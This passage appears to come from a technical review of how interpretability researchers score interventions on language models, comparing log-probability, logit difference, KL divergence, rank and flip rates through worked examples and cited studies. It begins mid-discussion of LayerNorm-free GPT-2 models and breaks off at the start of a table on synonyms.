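They also made versions of the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm by replacing the variable scale with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and retraining briefly after each replacement. On filtered text, the new models' average loss was 0.03 to 0.10 nats per token higher than that of the best comparison model. The error in direct logit attribution fell to zero, which is guaranteed when the scale is fixed.

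Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate on 480 indirect object identification prompts. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the method's error, because normalisation removes any change that only lengthens or shortens the vector, which makes the gradient zero in that direction. The main errors must therefore come from other nonlinear parts of the network.

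### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons seem to work mainly by changing the final scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last MLP. Entropy measures how spread out the model's distribution is. These neurons have unusually large output weights, but the vectors they write have almost no direct effect on the logits.

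In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the vector have almost no influence on any of them. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Their output makes the final vector longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. For example, if a neuron adds a vector at right angles to the existing one and 1.73 times as long, the total length doubles and the logits halve.

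To test this, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it frozen at its original value. They compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons from the same layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Changes in the scale accounted for about 80% of the effect of such neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

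One neuron in GPT-2 Small had a particularly strong effect on the model's predictions for repeated text. The researchers fed the model 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which makes the second half easy to predict. When they capped the neuron's activation during the copy at its first-half average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. In natural text with repeated phrases, it fell by up to 20%.

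On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right and prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. Ablating it therefore raises the log-probability of the right token in the first case and lowers it in the second. In an experiment that uses only prompts the model answers correctly, such a neuron would appear to suppress the right answer specifically, although it reduces the model's confidence in whichever answer the model favours. Repeating the ablation with the scale frozen would distinguish these two effects.

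The models without LayerNorm provide a stronger test, because the neurons are still there but can no longer change the scale. In the original GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that ablating the top three confidence neurons (their name for entropy neurons) reduced entropy by more than 3% but changed the average loss by only 0.1%, probably because increases on some tokens cancelled decreases on others. In the version without LayerNorm, the ablation changed neither entropy nor loss. That version was also more confident overall, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86.

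GPT-2 XL was an exception, since ablating its top three neurons shifted confidence in the opposite direction. A test in GPT-2 Small suggests that losing these neurons isn't the only reason the models without LayerNorm differ. Ablating the top three neurons in a retrained model that kept LayerNorm made its entropy match that of the model without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06 nats.

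Rescaling alone can't change which token ranks first, but ablating entropy neurons sometimes does. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that stated a falsehood and then began to repeat it, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 and recorded whether its top answer came from the prompt, its training or neither. Of the answers that originally came from neither, 2.5% switched to the one in the prompt, compared with 0.3% when they ablated random neurons. Of those that originally came from training, only 0.4% switched to the prompt, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Something other than rescaling must cause these switches, such as the neurons' small direct effects on particular logits. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the effects of ablating entropy neurons differed less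 clearly from those of ablating random ones.

Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text. One such neuron in Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. Ablating a neuron like this could change the target's log-probability because the target is a common or rare token, even if the neuron plays no part in finding the answer.

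### Plotting logits and probabilities together

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, show that researchers can miss information by looking only at logits or only at probabilities. They studied how three models, including the open model Olmo 7B Instruct, choose among the letters A to D in multiple-choice questions. They patched activations at the final prompt position and also applied the unembedding to the vector after each layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. They plotted both logits and probabilities for each method.

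Patching in Olmo showed that the choice of letter entered the final position mainly at layer 24. The chosen letter's logit and probability then rose most at layers 26 and 29. At layer 31, the logits of all tokens rose, but the probabilities didn't change. Layer 31 would have seemed to promote the answer if only logits had been measured. A uniform rise of this kind cancels out of log-probability, as when every logit in the four-token example rises by 1.

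Probabilities would miss a component that suppresses an already unlikely letter, as they missed head 11.10 in GPT-2 small, but the logits would show it. Wiegreffe and colleagues still plotted probabilities, partly because the typical size of the logits differs between models, which makes logits harder to compare across them.

When attention and MLPs were examined separately, both strongly raised the answer letters' logits at layer 29 on questions that ask for the best ending to a passage. The MLP raised all four letters about equally, while attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the chosen letter and the others. The MLP's effect measured by log-probability would be large if the four letters started with little of the total probability, and almost zero if they already had nearly all of it.

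The number of worked examples in the prompt can change the target's log-probability. With three examples, Olmo's last layers raised the logits of all four answer letters, and the chosen letter ended up with almost all the probability. Without examples this didn't happen, so the right letter's log-probability would be lower, even though the model picked it about as often.

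## When does comparing two tokens give a different answer?

Many studies of circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour, score interventions by the logit difference and not by the target's log-probability. It is the default in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, give it as their example of a task score. Since the target's and the foil's log-probabilities contain the same log-normaliser, subtracting one from the other removes it:

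log p(target) − log p(foil) = z(target) − z(foil)

An intervention changes the logit difference by the change in the target's log-probability minus the change in the foil's. The logit difference and the target's log-probability therefore give the same effect only if the foil's log-probability does not change.

### What the subtraction removes

To continue "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", a model has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. Suppose a head helps only with the first part, by adding 2 to the logit of every name. Suppose also that without this head "Mary" has a probability of 0.3, "John" 0.1 and all other names together 0.1. The head raises the probability of "Mary" to 0.53, a gain of 0.57 nats in log-probability, but doesn't change the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Researchers studying how the model chooses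 between the two names can ignore this head, so the logit difference suits their question. If they want to explain why the model predicts "Mary" at all, log-probability is the better measure, because the head is part of the explanation.

Heimersheim and Nanda also argue that the logit difference suits the way transformers work. Apart from the final normalisation, it depends on a single fixed direction in the residual stream, the target's unembedding vector minus the foil's. They give the example of a component that subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has appeared twice. If "John" is the repeated name, this adds 1 to the Mary–John difference whatever the other components do, but its effect on the log-probability of "Mary" depends on how likely "John" was beforehand. "Mary" gains 0.07 nats if "John" had a probability of 0.1, and 0.84 nats if it had a probability of 0.9.

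Unlike log-probability, the logit difference doesn't saturate. In an example that Heimersheim and Nanda plot for GPT-2 medium, the log-probability of the right answer levels off after layer 17, when that answer has become the model's top guess. The model can still become much more confident after that point, which would increase the logit difference.

### Recovery or damage?

The drawback is that a difference can rise because the foil fell. Suppose GPT-2 gives "Paris" a probability of 0.03 and "Rome" 0.60 on a corrupted prompt about the Colosseum. Here are three patches that all raise the logit difference by 3.0:

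| Patch | Change in log p("Paris") | Change in log p("Rome") | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" | +2.5 | −0.5 | +3.0 |
| Subtracts 3 from the logit of "Rome" | +0.8 | −2.2 | +3.0 |
| Makes all 50,257 tokens equally likely | −7.3 | −10.3 | +3.0 |

The last patch has destroyed the model's ability to predict anything, and the probability of "Paris" is now 0.00002. By logit difference, it looks as successful as the patch that supplies the right answer, because the corrupted run favoured "Rome" so strongly that a tie between the two tokens counts as progress. If the difference in the clean run were +3.0, the last patch would appear to have recovered exactly half of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a particular concern because corrupted runs usually give the wrong answer a high probability.

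Log-probability shows the damage in this case only because the probability of "Paris" started well above 1 in 50,257. If it had started at one in a million, the same flattening would have raised its log-probability by 3.0 nats.

Milder damage helps more targets. If a patch shrinks every logit by a small fraction ε, the target's log-probability changes by about

ε × (−log p(t) − H)

where H is the entropy of the distribution before the patch. The target gains whenever its probability is below e^(−H). With an entropy of 2 nats that threshold is 0.135, so even "Paris" at 0.03 would gain a little. The protection that log-probability offers is therefore weaker when a harsher corruption leaves the target less likely to begin with.

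Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits or log-probabilities of the two answers separately. This distinguishes the three patches in the table, but it can't distinguish flattening from a real recovery for the one-in-a-million target, because both raise the target and lower the foil. Printing the patched model's top few tokens would reveal the flattening.

Patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, has the same problem. Damage to the model then lowers both the logit difference and the log-probability, so a patch that merely breaks it can make a component look necessary.

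### Heimersheim and Nanda's ratings

Heimersheim and Nanda rate five measures on four properties. The last column is a fault, so "yes" is the bad answer there.

| Measure | Continuous | Tracks confidence linearly | Compares "John" with "Mary" regardless of how likely a name is | False positive when a patch breaks the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logit | Yes | Yes (typically) | Yes | Maybe |
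| Log-probability | Yes | Not close to p = 1 | No | No |
| Probability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Binary measures | No | No | No | No |

Most of these ratings agree with the examples so far, but the "no" for log-probability in the last column is right only for targets like "Paris", with a probability of 0.03, and wrong for a target with a probability of one in a million. Raw probability also rises in that case, but only by 0.00002, which is too small to be mistaken for a recovery.

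The "yes" for the raw logit in the third column is harder to defend. The imagined head that adds 2 to the logit of every name also adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", so the raw logit can't distinguish favoring "Mary" over other names from expecting a name. Heimersheim and Nanda themselves warn that raw logits can pick up components that contribute to many tokens. The rating is right only in the narrower sense that changes to other names' logits don't affect the logit of "Mary".

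The logit difference is also not perfectly linear, because the final normalisation can rescale all the logits together.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, since each takes almost no extra compute once the model has run. They trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree, even though it is the only one with a definite "yes" for false positives in their table. That seems reasonable for tasks with an obvious foil, as long as researchers also check the two log-probabilities.

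### Choosing the foil

In patching experiments, the natural foil is the answer to the corrupted prompt, such as "Rome" for the Colosseum. The choice of foil affects which components have a measured effect. In the four-token example, a component that lowers the logit of "Rome" by 1 raises the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" by 1 but doesn't change the difference between "Paris" and "London".

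Without a corrupted prompt, researchers can compare the target with its strongest rival. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma4. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The researchers replaced selected experts at up to three layers, at the final prompt position of multiple-choice questions. They scored each replacement by the logit of the reference answer minus the logit of its rival. The rival was the token with the highest logit in the unedited run, excluding the reference answer, and it didn't have to be one of the options. Both tokens stayed fixed for every intervention on that question, whether or not the model had answered it correctly.

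A score that compares the answer with whichever rival is strongest after the intervention has a kink where the strongest rival changes, which makes the score harder to predict from gradients. Suppose the answer has a logit of 2.0 and two rivals have logits of 1.9 and 1.8. An intervention that lowers only the first rival's logit, by 0.5, raises the answer's lead over that rival from 0.1 to 0.6. The answer's lead over the strongest rival rises only to 0.2, because the second rival is now the strongest.

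Xu and colleagues had reason to avoid extra kinks because they were trying to predict the effect of later layers switching experts. Replacing one expert can cause these switches, which make the answer's score jump. When they held the later selections fixed, the average error of a standard gradient-based prediction on Qwen3.6 fell from 0.055 to 0.0002 logit units. They could attribute nearly all of the error to the switches partly because the foil stayed the same.

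Choosing the comparison token in advance also stops researchers from trying several and reporting the one with the largest effect. The difference in log-probability between the answer and the most likely other token is still useful for checking whether the answer ranks first, since the difference is positive exactly when it does.

Another option is to compare the target with several alternatives at once. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) told small models to answer multiple-choice questions as, for example, a "good student" or an "Asian student". They picked questions that a model answered correctly with one persona and incorrectly with another, then patched activations from the correct run into the incorrect one. Their score was the change in the right option's logit minus the change in the average logit of all four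 options. They chose this score because some components help the right answer by lowering the logits of the wrong options, which wouldn't show up in the right option's logit alone.

Because the average includes the right option, Poonia and Jain's score equals three quarters of the difference between the right option's change and the average change of the other three. Raising the right option by 1 scores 0.75, and so does lowering all three wrong options by 1. Lowering a single wrong option by 1 scores 0.25, however likely that option was. The change in the right answer's log-probability does depend on how likely the wrong option was. Lowering an option with a probability of 0.001 by 3 scores 0.75 on Poonia and Jain's measure but adds only 0.001 nats to the right answer's log-probability.

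### Comparing the whole distribution

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence needs neither a target nor a foil. If P is the distribution without the intervention and Q the distribution with it, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × [log P(i) − log Q(i)]

The KL divergence is the average fall in log-probability over all tokens, weighted by each token's probability before the intervention. In the first four-token example, where an ablation lowered the logit of "Paris" by 2, the log-probability of "Paris" fell by 1.25 nats and that of each other token rose by 0.75. The KL divergence is therefore 0.61 × 1.25 − 0.39 × 0.75, or 0.47 nats.

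KL divergence is never negative, so a change in either direction counts as a deviation. This is useful when a model has heads that suppress the right answer. A proposed circuit that leaves them out can score above the full model on logit difference, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, but its KL divergence from the full model will show the mismatch. However, KL divergence alone doesn't show whether a component helps or hurts the answer.

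KL divergence also responds to changes unrelated to the task. Suppose that, after the prompt about the store, "Mary" has a probability of 0.5, "the" 0.2 and "a" 0.1. An ablation that swaps the probabilities of "the" and "a" produces a KL divergence of 0.069 nats, though the probabilities of "Mary" and "John" don't change. An ablation that lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.5 produces only 0.031 nats, though the log-probability of "Mary" falls by 0.28. Ranking components by KL divergence would therefore put the one that affects the choice of article above the one that affects "Mary".

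KL divergence also doesn't reliably detect a broken model. Suppose the clean run gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and the corrupted run gives it one in a million. An intervention that breaks the model by making every token equally likely would still bring the corrupted run's output at least 1.6 nats closer to the clean distribution.

Small effects are hard to compute accurately with KL divergence, because it shrinks with the square of the change. If "Mary" starts at 0.5, lowering its logit by 0.001 changes its log-probability by 0.0005 nats but produces a KL divergence of only about 0.0000001. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects circuit research by ablating single connections between components and comparing the KL scores from a widely used library with accurate values. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the score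 was negative or off by more than 10% for 19% of connections on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, and for 59% in GPT-2 medium.

These errors affected scores below about one millionth, so they changed which weak connections passed a threshold but did not change the 1,000 strongest. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, only 38% of the 1,000 top-scoring connections in GPT-2 medium belonged in the top 1,000. Yang and colleagues removed almost all the errors by computing the divergence directly from the logits instead of from rounded probabilities.

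### How much does the measure change the circuit?

The evidence is mixed on whether the choice of outcome measure changes the conclusions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that, on the indirect object task, different combinations of corruption method and outcome measure find different subsets of the known heads, and no combination finds them all. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports differences of logits or probabilities because some of Pythia-160M's token probabilities round to zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. However, its experiments with KL divergence led to qualitatively similar conclusions.

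Differences between circuits are also hard to attribute to the measure, since the same measure can produce different circuits. Makou and colleagues studied how five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Their main method removes a connection if doing so keeps the KL divergence from the full model at the final prompt position below a threshold. They ran it three times, each on a fresh sample of words of similar frequency. Two such circuits shared only 21% to 73% of the connections that appeared in either. The overlap with circuits from a gradient-based method fell within that range, at 28% to 60%.

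Yet the different circuits did much the same thing. In the models above 70 million parameters, the connections that most circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So two measures may select different connections because the model has several routes to the same answer. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is a better test of whether the mechanisms differ than counting shared connections.

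A circuit can also score well on average logit difference without reproducing the full model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the best-known circuit for the indirect object task, a set of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, by replacing everything outside it with average activations. On a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the full model, the circuit scored 0.956 on logit difference. But when the full model preferred the wrong name, the circuit also preferred it only 15.2% of the time. These errors hardly affect the average because they are rare, occurring on 225 of the 26,000 prompts in one test set.

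Searching for circuits with KL divergence helped only in part, even though matching the whole distribution favors circuits that copy the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Two circuits found this way reproduced 11.8% and 41.7% of the errors, and the second needed 6,498 connections. Giving the error prompts half of the total weight during the search raised one method's average from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on the prompts that the model got right fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Restoring omitted heads worked much better. Making 63 additions to the 26-head circuit, each restoring one head at one position in the prompt, raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

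## How does log-probability compare with rank, top-k and accuracy?

Log-probability, logit difference and KL divergence are graded measures, so even a slight change in the relevant logits changes their values. Rank, top-k measures and accuracy depend only on the order of the tokens, so they stay the same until one token overtakes another.

### Measures that depend on order

Some papers count the top token as rank 1 and others as rank 0. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model ranks the right answer first. A flip rate is the share of prompts for which an intervention changes the model's answer.

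Papers define a flip differently. Suppose a patch is meant to change the answer from "Mary" to "John", but "the" becomes the top token. This is a flip if any change of top token counts, but not if "John" has to come first. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare only the two candidate answers, so they would count it if "John" now scores higher than "Mary". Poonia and Jain checked whether the right option had the highest logit among the four options, ignoring all other tokens.

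None of these measures changes when an intervention only rescales the logits, so they avoid the confidence effects that can move a log-probability.

### Large gains without a flip, and flips without a large gain

Suppose an intervention raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.001 to 0.03 while "Rome" stays at 0.60. The log-probability of "Paris" rises by 3.4 nats, but the model still answers "Rome". Another intervention raises "Paris" from 0.48 to 0.52 while "Rome" falls from 0.50 to 0.46. The log-probability of "Paris" rises by only 0.08 nats, but the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

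A token's probability limits how low it can rank. Every token ranked above the target is at least as probable as the target, and the probabilities add up to 1, so a token with probability p must be among the top 1/p tokens. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.03, it must be among the top 33. The token in 100th place can't have a probability above 0.01. A token is guaranteed first place only if its probability is above 0.5.

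Far down the ranking, thousands of tokens have almost the same logit, so a small change in the target's logit can change its rank a lot. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model in which some layers store earlier text in a matrix that each new token updates. Young removed one learned component from this memory at 150 positions where it was active. The log-probability of the token that the component promotes fell by a median of 0.116 nats, or about 11% of its probability. Its median rank fell by about 9,000 places, from 68,485 to 77,444, but the token had almost no chance of appearing either way.

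Top-k measures miss any changes outside the top k. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for editing facts in models, therefore tracks the target's rank as well as displaying the ten most probable tokens.

### One sweep, several answers

Heimersheim and Nanda show how much the choice of measure can matter within a single experiment. They patched GPT-2 medium at successive layers on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plotted several measures of the same runs. Rank jumped near layer 15, when the right answer moved into second place and then first, but otherwise barely changed. Probability jumped near layer 17, although the logit difference rose only modestly there. Log-probability then flattened because of saturation.

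Someone who plotted only rank would look for the mechanism around layer 15, while someone who plotted only probability would look around layer 17. The layers can differ because a token can rank first by a narrow margin while its probability is still low.

Thresholds also distort how much credit each component gets. Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 0.60 in the corrupted run and leads "Paris" by 3.5 logits, and that four heads each add 1 to the logit of "Paris". Patching any one of them raises the log-probability of "Paris" by about 0.97 nats but leaves "Rome" first, so top-1 accuracy gives all four a score of zero. If researchers patch them cumulatively, top-1 accuracy gives all the credit to the fourth head patched, whichever head it is.

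In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022), researchers zeroed parts of the MLP outputs while a model completed memorized idioms. Doing this in layers 11 to 24 left the correct word ranked first. Removing the weaker contributions in layers 2 to 4 lowered it by 60 places, and interventions in layer 1 lowered it by more than 6,000. The word's probability, however, depended heavily on the middle and upper layers. The upper layers seem irrelevant to recall when measured by rank, but they raise the probability of a word that is already first.

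### Targets that rose but never appeared

Young also tested whether edits to the model's memory could make it produce a chosen token. For each target, Young used a formula to find the direction that should raise the target's logit, then wrote it into the memory at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own update. The model then generated 20 tokens, always choosing the most likely token, and Young recorded whether the target appeared among them.

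| Targets (300 trials each) | Median change in rank | Appeared without the edit | Appeared with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initially ranked 100–1,000 | 517 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Common tokens, out of context | 17,526 | 0% | 0% |
| Rare tokens | 16,800 | 0% | 0% |
| Semantic targets, out of context | 4,039 | 0% | 0% |

Measured by ranks gained, the edit worked best on tokens that never appeared. According to Young, the last three groups started at rank 17,000 or worse. The median gain in log-probability at the first generated token was 1.27 nats, both for the first group and for all four together. A gain of 1.27 nats multiplies a token's probability by 3.6. A token ranked 17,000th has a probability of at most 0.00006, so this gain would raise it to at most about 0.0002.

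Even the 100th token could reach only 0.036, which would rarely be enough to rank first at the first generated token. But the targets in the first group had 20 chances to appear, and a third of them appeared without any edit. The 100% result therefore covers longer output, not just the first token.

The sample is also smaller than the 300 trials in each group suggest, because those trials cover only 60 combinations of prompt and target (30 prompts with two targets each), each edited in five places. A stronger edit didn't always work better. In the first group, the success rate was 66.7% at both half strength and double strength, which Young attributes to the edit overwhelming the surrounding context. In another model, Mamba-2, the edit changed neither the targets' log-probabilities nor how often they appeared.

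*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) compared several ways to steer models toward a concept and found a similar gap. All of them made related tokens more probable, even when they didn't change the text. A researcher would miss these effects by looking only at the text, but might overestimate how well the steering worked by looking only at the probabilities.

### Half the logit difference, but few flips

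Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, reported both kinds of measure for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, trying to make the model predict the repeated name instead of the right one. Some of their patches replaced a whole activation, while others changed it only along a single direction. Their graded measure was

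fractional decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before)

A score of 0% means no change, 100% means the two names are equally likely, and anything higher means the wrong name is more likely than the right one. Another measure was how often the model predicted the wrong name after the patch.

| What they patched | Average fractional decrease | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
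| All hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction that most shifts later heads' attention between the names | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The right name led by about 3.5 logits on average. A 46.7% decrease leaves a lead of about 1.9 logits, so the model usually still gives the right name, and the flip rate is close to zero. Makelov and colleagues argue that the effect still matters because several components often carry the same signal. Three components with this effect would together flip the answer if their effects added up.

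However, Makelov and colleagues think the model doesn't normally use the direction in this example. Patching the whole MLP has almost no effect, and they argue that patching the learned direction activates a usually dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute whether such effects are illusions. Either way, the graded measure detected an effect that the flip rate almost missed, but it couldn't show whether the effect was part of the model's normal computation.

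The last row shows that the average can exceed 100% without most answers flipping. If the fractional decreases on three prompts are 80%, 90% and 170%, the average is 113%, but the model prefers the wrong name on only one of the three. The formula divides by the initial lead, so a few prompts with a small lead can pull the average up.

Flip rates can also hide large differences between interventions once most answers have flipped. On movie reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied one learned direction of Qwen2.5-0.5B's final state from one run into another. This moved the log-odds between the two answers about three times as far as copying the whole state. A flip rate scores the two interventions equally wherever the whole-state copy already flips the answer. The log-odds show that copying the learned direction shifts the model's output much further than changing the input does.

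### Exploring and confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend graded measures for exploratory work, in which researchers patch components one at a time to find which ones contribute. They think discrete measures can suit confirmatory work, which tests whether a proposed circuit is enough for the model to do the task. At that stage, researchers often want to know whether the model gets the answer right.

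That division seems right to me only for what it assigns to each stage, since a single experiment can use both.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in its own answers. They gave each confidence level a different first token so that they could read the rating from a single next-token distribution. They then replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages and restored clean activations at one position and layer at a time.

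The corruption changed the first token on every trial and reduced the logit difference between the original rating and the alternatives to nearly zero. Restoring the newline just after the answer partly reversed both changes, with the largest recovery at layer 25. Restoring the final prompt position reversed them almost completely, but only after layer 30. Because the two measures agree, the pattern is less likely to result from where a threshold fell.

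Kumaran and colleagues' flip rate counted any change in the top confidence token, so damage to the model could raise it too. To check for this, they also swapped activations between trials with the same confidence. Swaps between high- and low-confidence trials changed the ratings more than these control swaps did, and in the expected direction.

### When an interface returns only the top tokens

Researchers who patch activations need access to the model's internals, so they can usually compute the log-probability of every token. Through a commercial API, they can typically change only the prompt, and they get few log-probabilities or none. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. The values also fluctuated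 between identical requests, so measuring an effect as small as 0.08 nats would take repeated requests.

Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025), in *MORABLES*, could get the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4o, but none from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models they tested. A post in an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series stating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities.

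The top 20 tokens usually hold nearly all the probability, between 95% and 99.7% across the 12 models in *HALT* (2026), but a particular token can still be missing. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) requested the top 200 tokens and still lacked at least one answer letter on 21.4% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The missing letters had so little probability that their absence hardly affected the normalized results. A missing token matters much more when the target is rare. None of the targets in Young's first group would have been in the top 20 before the edit.

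If the target is missing from the returned tokens, its log-probability can't be higher than the lowest value returned. Statisticians call such a value censored. Suppose the target is missing and the 20th and last token returned has a log-probability of −7. If the target then appears at −4 after a change of prompt, it has gained at least 3 nats, and it could have gained 10. If the target is missing both times, the data don't show whether its log-probability rose or fell.

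When a token is missing from the returned log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues fill in the lowest returned value. This is reasonable for detecting when a provider has changed a model, but it can give a misleading estimate of an effect on one token. If the target is outside the 20 returned tokens in both runs and the 20th token's log-probability rises from −7 to −6, the target appears to gain 1 nat, even if it became less likely.

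*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) instead divides the leftover probability equally among the missing answer options, and caps each share at the lowest probability among the returned options. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't bound an option's true probability. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) does not fill in missing probabilities. If the probabilities of the valid answers in the top 5 add up to less than 0.90, it excludes the case from analyses that need the full distribution.

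Exclusion also has a drawback when a study measures an effect on a rare target, because it can remove the prompts on which the target rose from the lowest starting point. Researchers can keep those prompts by recording each of their effects as a lower bound, such as "at least 3 nats", and reporting the median effect, which doesn't depend on how far above it the larger effects are.

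## How much does the result depend on which token is chosen as the target?

Every measure of a single token, such as log-probability or rank, requires choosing the token. Researchers usually choose it in one of five ways, and a change in log-probability means something different in each case.

| Target | Example | What its log-probability tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | "Paris", even if the model prefers "Rome" | Support for the right answer |
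| Model's own top prediction | "Rome", if that is what the model would write | Support for the answer the model was about to give |
| Word naming a concept | "dark", when steering towards darkness | Support for one word that expresses the concept |
| Option letter | "C" in a multiple-choice question | Support for whatever the prompt lists under C |
| Set of tokens | Every year after 1732 | Support for any acceptable answer |

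The reference answer and the model's top prediction are different tokens only when the model is wrong. In that case, an ablation that removes the cause of the error raises the log-probability of the reference answer and lowers that of the token the model originally predicted.

### The model's own top prediction

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* uses the top prediction as the target to compare three steps: extracting facts about a user from a conversation, deciding what to do with a stored fact (add, update, delete or nothing), and answering a question from memory. The researchers ended each prompt with the opening of a structured reply so that the next token would carry content. They dropped prompts where the top prediction was a quotation mark or a brace, and kept only cases that a larger model judged correct. The resulting circuits therefore describe how the models succeed and leave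 out whatever causes their mistakes.

The log-probability of a top prediction is also easy to lower, since anything that shrinks all the logits will do it. The researchers therefore compared ablating the features in a circuit with ablating random features in the same layers. In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), the gap between the two was 0.259 in probability for the decision step, but only 0.004 for extraction and 0.012 for answering, neither distinguishable from zero. They concluded that small models can route memories before they can reliably handle the content.

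The targets may explain part of that difference. The decision step has four acceptable words, whereas a fact or an answer can begin in many ways, so the top token for a fact or an answer may start with less probability to lose. In a second memory system, where the extraction step produces structured keywords instead of free sentences, extraction did show an effect in the smallest model. The researchers suggest that constraints on the output affect when a circuit becomes detectable.

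Another of their experiments shows how two targets can lead to different conclusions. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they copied the activations of ten features from one question into an unrelated one. This changed the top prediction in 110 of 200 cases and lowered the probability of the original answer by 47 percentage points, but the model never switched to the other question's answer. The features therefore matter for answering but don't carry the answer. Tracking only the original answer would have shown that the features matter, but not whether they carry an answer.

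### When many answers are right

Some prompts have more than one right answer. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tests GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending from 33 to 99 is valid. It scores the model by adding up the probabilities of the valid endings and subtracting the total for the invalid ones. The average score was 0.817 on a scale from −1 to 1.

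A single year would have been a poor substitute, because components promote different years. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 promote all the years after the start year, but the one in layer 11 seems to promote only about the first 50. The layer 11 MLP would therefore look helpful if the target were "40", but could look harmful if it were "90", because it promotes the competing years. The circuit's attention heads mostly promote the start year, which is a wrong answer, and the MLPs use that signal to promote the later years.

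Summing also has a drawback, because a model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how sharply the probabilities change around the start year, by subtracting the probability of the year before it from that of the year after. When the parts of the model outside their circuit received inputs from prompts with a start year ending in "01", the summed score fell from 0.817 to 0.727, but the sharpness score rose from 0.06 to 0.08. Zhang and colleagues still include the task, along with a version about prices, among the twelve in *Beyond Patching*.

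Hanna and colleagues used probabilities, but a set of tokens also has a log-probability:

log P(set) = log Σ p(i), summing over the tokens in the set

The tokens' probabilities have to be summed before taking the logarithm, because averaging their separate log-probabilities would give a token with almost no probability as much weight as the most likely one.

### Synonyms share probability

Suppose an intervention changes the completion of "She felt ill, so she went to see a" like this:

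| Target | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
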